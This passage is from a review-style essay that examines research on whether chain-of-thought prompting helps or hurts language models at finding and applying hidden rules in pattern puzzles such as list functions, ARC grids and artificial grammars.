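3. They labeled a saved state "recovering" if the model now gave the right answer, and "failed" if it did not. About 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.
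4. They averaged the recovering states, averaged the failed ones, and subtracted half of the second average from the first. The result is a direction in the space of possible hidden states.
5. They ran the direct prompt again and turned its last hidden state to point in that direction, once, before the model had written anything.

This raised accuracy well above what either prompt achieved.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B (% right) | Qwen 2.5 7B (% right) |
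|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46 | 52 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 69 | 77 |
| Direct prompt, turned toward the question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
| Direct prompt, turned toward the average direction for the task | 46 | 50 |
| Direct prompt, turned toward the question's failed states | 9 | 16 |

The models wrote 19 tokens per question on average, about a tenth as many as in a chain of thought. The method also worked where chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy. When asked to recommend a similar film, Llama was right 63% of the time with the direct prompt, 53% with a chain of thought and 86% with the question's own direction.

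Mehrafarin and Konstas decided whether a state was recovering by comparing the model's answer with the correct one, so every direction contains information about the correct answer to the same question on which they then tested it. This weakens the result as evidence for the prompt-design explanation, which is that the model could do the task all along and the two prompts failed to bring that ability out.

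If the model cannot solve a yes-or-no question, some of the roughly 200 saved states will still happen to make it say yes, and others no. If the right answer is yes, the yes states get the label "recovering". Their average will then push the model toward yes, and it will answer correctly without having solved the question.

On one set of questions about what caused an event, Qwen scored 56% with the direct prompt and 55% with a chain of thought. A simple classifier trained to tell recovering states from failed ones did barely better than chance on these questions, so the recovering states had little in common from one question to the next. Yet using each question's own direction raised accuracy to 86%. We would expect this pattern if the directions mostly moved the model toward "yes" on some questions and "no" on others.

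The arithmetic results are harder to dismiss. Llama's score on a set of multi-step calculations rose from almost 0% to 82%, and it wrote out short calculations before answering. Even the average direction for the task, which cannot hold the answer to each question, raised the score to 48%. Here the direction may act partly as a general push to work through the problem, as a chain-of-thought prompt does. Chain of thought scored 66%, higher than the average direction.

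Outside arithmetic, the gains mostly vanished when the direction did not depend on the individual question. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a predictor to guess the right direction from the direct prompt, without the answer, but it did no better than the direct prompt itself. They present the directions as proof that such states exist, and leave finding them without the answers to future work. They also set the hidden state directly, and nobody has shown that any text would put the model in the same state. The study shows that a model's weights can produce a right answer after two prompts have failed to get one. It does not show that the model could identify the right answer, which a better prompt would have to rely on.

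### Failures that persist across prompts

Besides two prompts, Gendron and colleagues tried answer options, computer programs, different numbers of examples, hints and several ways of having the model check its work. Most of these changed little, which is the best reply to the prompt-design explanation.

The hints were solved puzzles shown with their rules, and were meant to reveal whether the models had misunderstood the task. With one hint, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo improved from 30.1% to 35.5% on the list functions, a gain of only 1.3 standard errors, and more hints did not raise its score further. GPT-4's score did not change significantly.

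Checking helped when the check was reliable. In one method, the model wrote several programs and the experimenters discarded any that failed on the puzzle's own examples. This raised a later GPT-4's score on the list functions from 28.0% to 40.0%. The method is legitimate because it uses no knowledge of the answer, but it is not purely prompting because it needs a program to run the code. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged and revised its own answers, its score on the same puzzles fell from 41.6% to 32.3%.

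Almost nothing worked on pointer-value retrieval, a task whose rule takes one sentence to state and on which guessing gets 10%. The same filtering left the later GPT-4's score unchanged at 15.2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored between 8.0% and 20.8% with the various checking methods, even when it had eight attempts.

A few failed prompts should lower our confidence that good prompts are common, but they cannot rule that out, and even 100 failures would leave room for a rare prompt that works. Suppose that some share q of the prompts a careful experimenter might write would solve the task. The chance that n prompts picked independently all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. If we call a result surprising when its chance is below 5%, q could be as high as 95% before one failure would be surprising. After six failures q could still be 39%, and after 100 it could be 3%.

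The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, and these were not. Nearly all of them asked the model to find a pattern in a few examples, and they differed in what came next. For pointer-value retrieval, none of them told the model that one number in the list might indicate where to look. A prompt that did would reveal half of the rule, so a higher score would show that the model can apply a rule, but not whether it could have found it.

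## Did the models understand the task, find the rule and apply it?

To solve one of these puzzles, a model must follow the instructions, find the rule and apply it. Following the instructions means treating the examples as cases of one hidden rule and answering in the requested form. When Gendron and colleagues claim that the models understood the task, they could mean any of these three abilities.

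In one transcript, GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the instructions and applied its own rule correctly, but the rule was wrong. The hidden rule replaced the second number in a list with an 8, so [4, 7, 6, 9, 0] became [4, 8, 6, 9, 0] and [2, 3, 9, 5] became [2, 8, 9, 5]. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model wrote that the rule adds 1 to the second number, and it turned [0, 3, 1] into [0, 4, 1]. Adding 1 fits the first example but not the second, where the 3 would become a 4.

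In several follow-up experiments, Gendron and colleagues had Python do part of the work or gave the model extra information:

| Experiment | Who finds the rule | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct or chain-of-thought answer | The model | The model |
| Multiple choice | The model, with the options as clues | The model |
| A program instead of an answer | The model | Python |
| A program, after hints | The model, after seeing the rules of other puzzles | Python |
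| Several programs, filtered | The model proposes, Python rejects | Python |

None of these experiments gave the model the rule to apply, so none tested rule application separately.

### Following the instructions

The weakest models often failed here. LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, tended to add more examples to the list instead of solving the puzzle. It got 1.2% of the list functions right. Alpaca, a version of the same model that was trained to follow instructions, got 18.8%. Gendron and colleagues thought this training had taught Alpaca what to produce but little about how to solve the puzzles.

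The GPT models rarely had this problem on the list functions, where the programs they wrote almost always ran and printed an answer.

Each hint included the Python function that solved its puzzle. If GPT-4 had failed because it did not know what kind of thing a rule was, a few hints should have raised its score. They made no significant difference, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's small gain could easily be due to chance.

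In one puzzle, [42, 0, 0, 42, 0, 42, 0, 42, 42, 0] became [42, 42, 42, 42], and the other examples also fit the rule "keep every copy of the first number except one". The hints came from puzzles with quite different rules:

- keep the first two numbers
- drop the third number
- subtract each number from 99
- multiply each number by 2 or 3, depending on the length of the list

With one hint, GPT-4 wrote a program that kept every copy of the first number, which is one copy too many. With two, it kept only the first two copies, which gave the right answer for the new case by luck but would have failed on the list with five 42s. With three, it removed zeros and repeated numbers, and with four, it gave the same answer as with one.

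The hints therefore support the claim that GPT-4 could follow the instructions, at least for list functions. They cannot show whether it could apply the right rule, because no hint contained the rule for the puzzle being solved, and Python, rather than GPT-4, ran the programs.

The claim is weaker for the light puzzles. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 sets of them in English. With direct prompting, GPT-4 got 64.0% of the cases right, compared with 27.2% in the earlier study. Results were similar when the objects were written as numbers, so the large gap between notations had disappeared too. Qiu and colleagues used their own prompt and a slightly later version of GPT-4, so we cannot tell which change made the difference. But GPT-4's frequent failure to give a definite answer in the earlier test may be partly due to how it interpreted the instructions.

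### Finding the rule

When a model writes a program, Python applies the rule, so a program that runs but gives a wrong answer normally contains a wrong rule. Such programs are the best evidence in the study by Gendron and colleagues that rule induction was a bottleneck. For one pointer-value puzzle, GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Text-Davinci-3 all wrote functions that returned the most common number in the list, although this rule did not fit the examples.

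A model can get the right answer with the wrong rule. In one list task, the rule was to keep the first six numbers, and the new input was [1, 0]. Alpaca's program returned the list unchanged, which was correct only because the list had just two numbers.

To get around this, Gendron and colleagues also tested whether the programs could recognize the pattern. They mixed genuine examples with corrupted ones, in which the output did not fit the rule, and used each program to sort them. They measured success by information gain:

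IG = H(T) − H(T|P).

H(T) is the uncertainty about whether an example is genuine, which is 1 bit when half of them are. H(T|P) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the program's output. A perfect program would have an information gain of 1 bit, and a useless one would have a gain of 0. The gain was low for both GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and close to zero on pointer-value retrieval. Gendron and colleagues took this as a sign that the programs fitted particular examples and missed the general rule. However, a program whose rule fitted no examples would presumably reject both genuine and corrupted ones, so its gain would also be close to zero.

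To find a rule, a model has to propose candidates and choose between them, and the filtering experiment helps separate these two steps. Filtering raised the score of GPT-4-Turbo, the later version of GPT-4, by 12 points on the list functions, so the model could write the right program for some puzzles that it would have missed with a single attempt. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 31.6% with one program to 38.0% with eight.

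Other ways of choosing were less effective. When GPT-4-Turbo saw its program's errors and tried to repair them, it gained less than 2 points. When it filtered its plain answers by judging them itself, without running any code, its score rose from 26.8% to 28.4%. The models were apparently better at proposing rules than at noticing which ones were wrong. Filtering failed on pointer-value retrieval, which suggests that the candidates for that task rarely included the right rule.

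The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. Adding answer options raised GPT-4's score on the English shape puzzles by almost 29 points, and Text-Davinci-3's score on the symbolic ones from 23.4% to 45.2%. Gendron and colleagues emphasized how low the scores remained and concluded that the models could not recognize the right solution, but this is too strong for GPT-4, which scored far above chance.

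The models may also have been able to infer the answer from the options alone. In the puzzle whose answer is a large white hexagon, all eight options are hexagons, six of them are large, and white is the only color that appears more than once. Someone who saw only the options could choose correctly by combining the most common size, color and shape. This method also works on the other English multiple-choice puzzle that Gendron and colleagues print. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 used it, but a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model found the rule.

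### Applying the rule

Two other studies from 2023 examined proposing a rule separately from applying it. Both used early versions of GPT-4, so their scores are out of date, but their methods are still useful.

Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, used 100 colored-grid puzzles from ARC. For each one, GPT-4 wrote 64 possible rules in English. A person picked out a correct rule if there was one, and GPT-4 then wrote eight programs to carry it out, with up to three rounds of corrections. This shows where the puzzles were lost:

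- For 51 puzzles, none of the 64 rules was correct.
- For 16, GPT-4 had a correct rule but did not write a working program.
- It solved the other 33.

So rule induction was the more common point of failure. But even when people wrote the rules for all 100 puzzles, GPT-4's programs solved only 45, so finding the right rule would often not have been enough. Some of these failures came from how the rules were worded. One rule mentioned a "color pattern" on the left, and GPT-4 took this to mean the first three columns.

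The result most relevant to chain-of-thought prompting comes from a version without programs, in which GPT-4 had to apply the rule itself. It solved 19% of the puzzles whether it used its own rules or human-written ones, barely more than the 17% it solved with direct prompting. So on these grids, GPT-4 could fail to apply a rule even when it was given one.

Wang and colleagues got different results on list functions, where a correct rule in English almost always led to a correct program. GPT-4 solved 31% of 100 puzzles with direct prompting, 59% when it wrote 64 programs, and 69% when it wrote 64 rules first and a program for each. Gendron and colleagues had mostly found that asking for programs lowered scores. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues could choose among 64 programs by running them on the examples.

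Qiu and colleagues made the cleanest comparison between finding a rule and applying it. GPT-4 proposed up to five rules at a time, a program checked them against the examples, and GPT-4 revised the best one, for up to three rounds. A program and GPT-4 then each applied the final rule to new cases. Since both used the same rules, any difference between their scores comes from applying them. The table gives the percentage of puzzles on which each got every new case right.

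| Puzzles | Program applies the rule | GPT-4 applies it | GPT-4 applies it step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light puzzles | 59.0 | 47.0 | 25.0 |
| List functions | 61.2 | 50.0 | 48.4 |
| Small colored grids (MiniARC) | 14.6 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Invented words to color sequences (MiniSCAN) | 85.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4 did worse than the program on every set. The fall from 85% to zero is partly due to the scoring, which required all ten new cases in a puzzle to be right. GPT-4 got 67.6% of the individual cases right, so if errors were independent, its chance of getting all ten right would be 0.676¹⁰, or about 2%. The program got 93.3% of the individual cases right, so the gap per case is about 26 points, which is still large.

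Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The instruction made little difference on most of the puzzles and hurt performance on the light puzzles. GPT-4 already had a written rule and only had to apply it, so the difficulty of finding a rule can't explain the lack of improvement.

Giving a model the rule can help but may not be enough. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, could tell if all the numbers in a list were positive. One prompt gave only the task, while another also told the model to assume that the statement is true, read from left to right, and switch to false at the first counterexample. This procedure raised accuracy on short and medium lists, but accuracy collapsed with both prompts as the lists grew longer. A person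 would find the rule trivial, so the model's problem was carrying it out reliably.

### Scoring the rule and the answer separately

Researchers can also ask the model for both the rule and the answer and mark each. Beger, Yi and colleagues did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, three reasoning models that have since been superseded. They used 480 colored-grid puzzles from *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), each involving one simple idea, such as "inside and outside".

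The researchers sorted the stated rules into three classes. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended, "correct-unintended" if it worked on the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not work on them. In a separate check, pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of the rules.

When given the grids as text, o3 produced the right grid for about 76% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people managed with pictures. But about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people, so accuracy alone overstates how well o3 found the intended rules. The 7% figure is rough because about 19% of the human rules could not be classified.

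When the grids came as pictures, accuracy was misleading in the opposite direction:

| Model, with pictures and Python | Intended rule (%) | Right grid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.5 | 5.8 |

Gemini stated the intended rule about four times as often as it produced the right grid, so in at least three quarters of the cases where it stated the intended rule, its grid was wrong. Not all of these errors were failures to apply the rule, though. The models often got the size of the grid in the picture wrong, so they may have found the right rule but misread the grid they had to apply it to.

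A stated rule also doesn't show how the model found its answer. Beger and colleagues call a grid "faithful" if it agrees with the stated rule, which was true of over 90% of the cases they examined. (They presumably allowed for slips in drawing, because many wrong grids came with the intended rule.) This agreement makes the rules more credible as evidence, but it is not faithfulness in the sense used here, because the rule could still be post-hoc.

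Conversely, a model may answer correctly without having a rule it can state. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that some models matched people at learning to sort objects by a hidden logical rule. The paper acknowledges that these models may have computed an approximation that involves no logical operations.

Newer studies use another language model to grade stated rules, which makes it easier to grade them in large numbers. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models play text games with hidden rules. A judge model rates each stated rule from 0 to 2, and a separate measure tracks how efficiently the player completes the tasks. Two people also rated 99 of the explanations, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.84 and 0.79 between the judge and the two people, and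 0.795 between the two people).

*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) found that models with more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers. The paper takes this as evidence that better rule induction improves the answers. That is plausible, but a generally stronger model would probably do better at both, so the correlation does not show that one causes the other.

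### When several rules fit the examples

A few examples usually fit more than one rule, so a model that gives a "wrong" rule may have reasoned well. Gendron and colleagues admit this in their appendix, where they note that a lookup table pairing each input with its output fits any set of examples perfectly. They reply that a solver can still identify the expected rule by preferring short, simple rules.

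In *Patterns Over Principles* (2025), models had to work out from examples that the sums used base 7, where digits carry at 7 instead of 10. Some instead proposed ordinary addition plus a constant. In base 7, 25 + 34 = 62 and 16 + 23 = 42, both of which are the ordinary sum plus 3, so a solver who saw only these two sums could reasonably propose "add them and then add 3". But that rule gives 38 for 12 + 23, which is 35 in base 7 because nothing carries over.

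This matters for studies that compare a stated rule with the true one. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o gave a yes-or-no judgement on whether each stated rule matched the hidden one. Such a judge would reject "add 3" even if it fitted every example. The judge could also be lenient. One hidden chess rule let a piece move any number of squares in a straight line and then one diagonally. GPT-4o accepted "moves straight and then one square diagonally", which leaves out the distance of the straight move.

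The "correct-unintended" class avoids this problem because it separates rules that fit the examples from rules that don't. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the numbers that stood for their colors, and removed the first two. This worked on every example but gave the wrong grid in the test. o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects, which did not fit the examples, so ambiguity does not explain its error.

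By that standard, few of the failures that Gendron and colleagues print can be blamed on ambiguity. The rule "Add 1 to the second number" contradicts the example in which 3 becomes 8. For one pointer-value puzzle, GPT-3.5-Turbo proposed that the answer is the most frequent number, although one of the example lists contained six zeros and had the answer 1. Its answer to the new case was still right. In both puzzles, the model could have rejected its rule by checking it against the examples.

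More general evidence also suggests that ambiguity was a minor problem. Wang and colleagues found that, with one exception, every program that worked on all of an ARC puzzle's examples also worked on the new case. If many plausible rules had fitted the examples, more of these programs should have failed.

Qiu and colleagues checked the list-function puzzles by hand and judged that eight examples were generally enough to show the pattern. Gendron and colleagues normally gave four, so some of their puzzles may have been ambiguous. But when they gave 16, GPT-4's score rose only from 51.4% to about 60%. Even if that whole gain came from removing ambiguity, GPT-4's failures on the other 40% or so of the puzzles would need another explanation.

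## Why can writing out the reasoning lower accuracy on pattern tasks?

GPT-4's scores in 2023 mostly fell when it wrote out steps, so the steps may have done harm. The prompt-design and unfaithful-reasoning explanations both treat a chain of thought as merely failing to help. A third explanation, interference, is that a model can sometimes recognize a pattern without being able to describe it, and having to write out its reasoning disrupts that recognition.

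Interference could explain why a chain of thought did worse than a direct answer in the 2023 result, but not why so many of the direct answers were wrong.

### A drop on nine benchmarks

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, repeated the 2023 comparison on a much larger scale, with 16 models and 8,594 puzzles. Every puzzle gave a few examples of inputs and outputs and asked for the output for a new input. As in 2023, the examples contained no written reasoning. The researchers compared direct and chain-of-thought prompting with two more elaborate prompts:

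- **ReAct.** The model alternates between a "thought", an "action" and an "observation". It had no tools here, so it had to write the observations itself.
- **Tree of thought.** The model imagines three experts who each write down one step, share it with the group, and leave if they realize they are wrong.

Both are simplified versions of methods that normally involve many calls to a model. The table shows the average percentage of right answers.

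| Benchmark | Task | Direct | Chain of thought | ReAct | Tree of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Colored grids | 10.0 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| MiniARC | Small colored grids | 17.1 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| 1D-ARC | One-dimensional grids | 41.3 | 34.9 | 28.5 | 27.9 |
| RAVEN | Shape puzzles in symbols | 17.3 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| List functions | Lists of numbers | 44.6 | 38.8 | 35.3 | 31.6 |
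| SCAN | English commands to actions | 62.8 | 60.0 | 57.4 | 51.3 |
| MiniSCAN | Invented words to other invented words | 20.9 | 17.2 | 15.7 | 15.4 |
| COGS | Sentences to a formal notation | 19.7 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| SALT | English to an artificial language | 37.7 | 34.2 | 31.1 | 27.3 |

Direct answers were more accurate than chains of thought on every benchmark, by about 5 points on average. The two more elaborate prompts scored about 8 and 10 points below direct answers. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy in 126 of the 142 combinations of model and benchmark. The losses were larger on the grid and shape tasks (about 6 points) than on the four language tasks (about 4).

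Both studies tested GPT-3.5-Turbo. In this one, writing out the steps lowered its score from 42.2% to 31.1% on the list functions and from 12.8% to 5.8% on the shape puzzles, so the drops in 2023 were not limited to one experiment. Stronger models often lost less. DeepSeek-V3 gained 3 points on the list functions, though it lost 17 on COGS.

Some of these losses probably come from the output format. All the prompts required an answer in a fixed data format, and the ReAct prompt also required a last line labeled "Final Answer". Mistral Small 3 got 47.5% on 1D-ARC with direct prompting and exactly 0% with ReAct. Reasoning first is unlikely to make a model fail every puzzle when it could solve nearly half without it, so the scoring program probably couldn't parse its answers. The ReAct average therefore looks too low. The plain chain-of-thought scores have fewer such oddities, though a few on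 the shape puzzles also look suspicious.

### Shakespeare between the question and the answer

Zheng and colleagues first considered whether reasoning lowers accuracy by separating the answer from the examples. With direct prompting, the answer comes right after the examples and the new input. A chain of thought typically puts 150 to 500 tokens of reasoning in between, which might make it harder for the model to continue the pattern.

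To separate the effect of distance from the effect of reasoning, they had six models write irrelevant text before answering. The models either recited one to eight of Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down to one from a number between 50 and 400. Accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text got longer. (On COGS, some models refused to count down from 200 or more, which spoiled that part of the test.)

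This supports the distance explanation. But on MiniARC and COGS, the models did better after reciting irrelevant text than after reasoning about the puzzle, even when the irrelevant text was longer, so something about the reasoning itself must also have done harm. The comparison also makes it less likely that chain-of-thought lowered scores on those two benchmarks only because the scoring program misread long outputs.

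In a second test, the researchers collected each model's own chain of thought, used GPT-4o-mini to remove any final answer, and put the remaining steps before the examples. The model then had to answer directly. Accuracy was much higher than with an ordinary chain of thought, but still lower than with no reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues take this as further support for the distance explanation. It may be, but moving the steps also changes their role. A model that has just written "the rule is to add 1" tends to continue consistently with it, but the same sentence may have less influence when it appears before the examples. The improvement could come from bringing the examples closer to the answer or from weakening the influence of bad reasoning.

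### Right answers from wrong rules

The researchers then examined the reasoning itself, using the list functions and MiniSCAN. The models had to state the rule in one test and apply the true rule, which they were given, in another. They were worse at finding rules than at applying them, which agrees with most earlier evidence on rule induction.

If a chain of thought worked only by finding a rule and then applying it, a model should rarely solve a puzzle when it fails either of these tests. That was roughly true of the list functions. But on MiniSCAN, the models passed both tests on only 5.3% of the puzzles and answered 16.7% correctly with a chain of thought, so at least two thirds of the right answers must have come on puzzles where the model had failed at least one test.

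In one example, the hidden rule was to return everything after the first 0, so [20, 89, 0, 53, 73] became [53, 73]. Llama-3.1-405B wrote that the rule picks out numbers smaller than the number before them. Its Python function for this rule turns the new list, [18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93], into [89, 21, 53, 40]. But its final answer was [53, 40, 93], which is correct and unrelated to the rule it had just stated.

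Zheng and colleagues conclude that two processes contribute to the answer. In explicit reasoning, the model uses its written steps to search for a rule. Implicit reasoning is the unwritten pattern recognition a model uses when it answers directly. They propose that the model usually finds the wrong rule through explicit reasoning but still gets many answers right through implicit reasoning, which is less reliable than it would be without the intervening text.

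To measure the two contributions, they sorted the right answers that followed a chain of thought into three groups:

1. The model stated the right rule and also got the puzzle right with direct prompting.
2. It stated a wrong rule but got the puzzle right with direct prompting.
3. It stated the right rule but got the puzzle wrong with direct prompting.

On the list functions, right answers that only the implicit process could have produced were 7.5 times as common as those that only the explicit process could have produced. On MiniSCAN, they were 3.6 times as common.

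These ratios are suggestive, but they do not measure causes. A correct direct answer shows that the model could solve the puzzle without written steps, but it does not show that the model used the same process when it wrote them. The grouping also has no category for correct answers on puzzles where both the stated rule and the direct answer were wrong.

Still, the Llama example does not fit well with the claim that models fail because their reasoning is unfaithful. Llama got the right answer only because it did not follow the rule it had written, which makes its chain unfaithful in the strict sense. If Gendron and colleagues used "faithful" to mean sound, as they probably did, the new results fit their claim much better, because the written rules were often wrong.

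A chain of thought might do better if the model had learned to check and revise its rules. Zheng and colleagues tested three reasoning models on MiniARC, COGS and the shape puzzles. The best, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 26.8%, against 26.5% for DeepSeek-V3 with direct prompting. The researchers emphasize how small this gain is, since the reasoning models wrote about 40 times as many tokens as models that answered directly. But DeepSeek-V3 averaged only about 13% when it wrote an ordinary chain of thought, so long reasoning can apparently recover most of the accuracy that short reasoning loses. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current reasoning models can do.

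### Tasks on which thinking hurts people

Psychologists have known for decades that people do some tasks worse when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used six such tasks to predict where a chain of thought would hurt models. They don't claim that models and people think alike, only that some tasks may be hard to put into words for both. GPT-4o took all six:

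| Task | Direct | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a made-up word follows the same pattern as 15 others | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Pick out a face among similar faces | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learn labels that have exceptions | 2.9 passes through the list | 12.5 passes |
| Notice whether two statements contradict each other | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judge when water will reach the rims of two tilted cups | 38% | 40% |
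| Choose the best of four apartments (clear winner) | 80% | 87% |

The made-up words are closest to the puzzles of 2023. A computer generated them from an artificial grammar, a network of rules about which letter can follow which. Half of the test words followed the grammar, and the other half had one letter changed. People can learn to recognize such words without being able to state the rules, and some studies have found that they do worse when told to look for rules.

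Most of the other models also lost accuracy on this task, by 2 to 9 points. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored slightly higher with written steps.

The researchers' largest figure, a drop of 36.3 points, comes from comparing two different models. On a sample of 440 words, GPT-4o got 94.0% right with direct prompting, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 57.7%. The researchers couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning to get direct answers from it, so the gap could reflect other differences between the models. Comparing GPT-4o with itself gives much better evidence. With a chain of thought, its accuracy fell by about 31 points to 62.5%, apparently on the same sample.

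The experiment on exceptions shows more clearly how the written reasoning did harm. The model had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles. It guessed the labels, received feedback, and repeated the list until it got all ten right or reached 15 passes. One feature predicted the label for eight of the vehicles. Each vehicle also had a unique license plate, so the model could get all ten right by looking up the plates in the earlier feedback, which was still in its prompt.

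With direct prompting, GPT-4o usually got all ten right by the second or third pass. With a chain of thought, after 15 passes it still got about eight right, the score it would get by following the general rule and ignoring the exceptions. Liu and colleagues think the reasoning led the model to favor a simple rule over the answers it had been given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus also needed more than twice as many passes with a chain of thought as without one.

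When the researchers explicitly told the model to match license plates, chain-of-thought prompting did as well as direct prompting. This supports the prompt-design explanation, although the new prompt gave away the strategy. For the artificial grammars, prompts that suggested a more suitable way of reasoning helped only a little.

The tasks with mixed results show the limits of the comparison with people. Written steps helped GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B a great deal at spotting contradictions, but slightly hurt Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro on most of the same questions. They did not significantly change the results of any of the five models tested on the tilted cups. On the apartments, the steps mostly helped, probably because the models could refer back to every feature and add up the advantages, whereas people had to remember the features. However, Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 42% to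 6% when the apartments were close in quality, mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

Liu and colleagues checked whether their method had found unusually harmful cases by comparing their 50 results with random samples of 50 from 378 earlier comparisons of direct and chain-of-thought prompting. None of 100,000 samples had a larger average loss. This test exaggerates the certainty because it treats the 50 results as independent, although they come from only six tasks and results from the same task tend to be similar. The large losses on the first three tasks are convincing without the test.

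### Too much arithmetic

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin and colleagues studied what goes wrong in the reasoning steps. They showed eight models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked them to state the rules, some of which were normal and others invented. One invented poker rule gave special value to five consecutive prime numbers.

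Most models found over 90% of the normal rules. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 got 55–65% right, while the reasoning models got less than 25%. But the reasoning models were separate models, not GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 with reasoning switched on, and two of them had only 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o also judged the models' rules, including its own. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence that reasoning interferes than a test of one model with two prompts would be.

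The analysis of errors doesn't depend on that comparison. Two annotators read the failed reasoning of three models and classified what had gone wrong:

| Error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Using arithmetic where it doesn't belong, such as treating card suits as numbers | 40–61% |
| Generalizing from too few examples | 10–29% |
| Inventing a rule with no support in the examples | 11–26% |
| Breaking the problem into the wrong parts | 3–14% |
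| Stopping too early or too late | 1–8% |

The ranges cover the different games and models. The most common error was to start calculating when a chess piece moved in an odd way, which is easy to understand if the models learned to reason largely from mathematics.

Jin and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of how errors build up. Let eₖ be the distance between the model's current belief and the truth after step k. Then

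eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ,

where αₖ measures how well the step is aimed at the real problem, γₖ is how far the model shifts its belief in response, and εₖ is random error in carrying out the step. Suppose that γ is 0.5. If α is 0.8, each step removes 40% of the remaining error, apart from the noise. If α is −0.4, because the model is pursuing an irrelevant idea, each step adds 20%, and after ten steps the error is about six times as large as at the start.

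From this they argue that accuracy first improves as the reasoning gets longer and then gets worse. This argument is less convincing because, if α and γ stay the same at every step, the original error and the noise together only move steadily toward a fixed level. The later decline has to come from an extra term the researchers add for steps that vary in how well they are aimed. The formula illustrates how reasoning could do harm, but it doesn't show that models work this way.

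The more useful result comes from changing the prompts. The researchers tried three changes:

- a template that told the model to identify the relevant objects, propose rules and then check them against new cases
- worked examples that avoided arithmetic
- a limit of 1,000 tokens

All three helped, and combining them usually helped most. Accuracy rose by 20–40% on some of the invented rules in chess and dice. The reasoning models then did better than those without reasoning in most games.

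This is good evidence for the prompt-design explanation, because the researchers changed only how the models reasoned and didn't retrain them. It is also a direct counterexample to the claim that prompt quality has little impact. But the worked examples hinted at what kind of rule to look for, and the researchers had designed the changes after studying errors on the same games. The models without reasoning got no comparable help. A fairer test would be to write the template using one set of games and try it on another.

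Interference and poor prompts can therefore both explain the lower accuracy. An open-ended request to reason may lead a model to use arithmetic or an oversimplified rule, and a more specific request may prevent this.

### Where written steps help

Chain-of-thought prompting owes its good reputation mainly to mathematics. In *To CoT or Not to CoT*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared the method with direct prompting, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompting and 56.1% without it.

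Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results, with gains as large as 67 points on school arithmetic and almost none on commonsense questions or reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in either the question or the model's response.

They also tried several chain-of-thought prompts and found only slight differences between them. Adding worked examples made little difference to which tasks benefited. They adapted the answer-extraction program to each model and dataset, so scoring errors are less of a worry. For common benchmarks, this is evidence against the idea that a bad prompt is usually the reason chain-of-thought fails to improve accuracy.

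Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it has a natural translation into a formal system, as "12 × 4" does. A solver can then carry out the calculation. They found that written steps help mostly with the calculation, because the model can write down intermediate results instead of computing everything at once. Pattern puzzles are full of numbers and symbols, but nobody has supplied the formula, and most of the task is finding it. Written steps should therefore help less with these puzzles.

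So written steps should help a model apply a long rule it already has, but not necessarily help it find one. The evidence is a good fit for the prediction about finding rules but a weaker fit for the one about applying them, since early GPT-4 gained little from step-by-step instructions even when it only had to apply a rule. The figures for logic can't resolve this because that category includes both inductive and deductive puzzles, so a gain on the deductive puzzles could mask a loss on the inductive ones.

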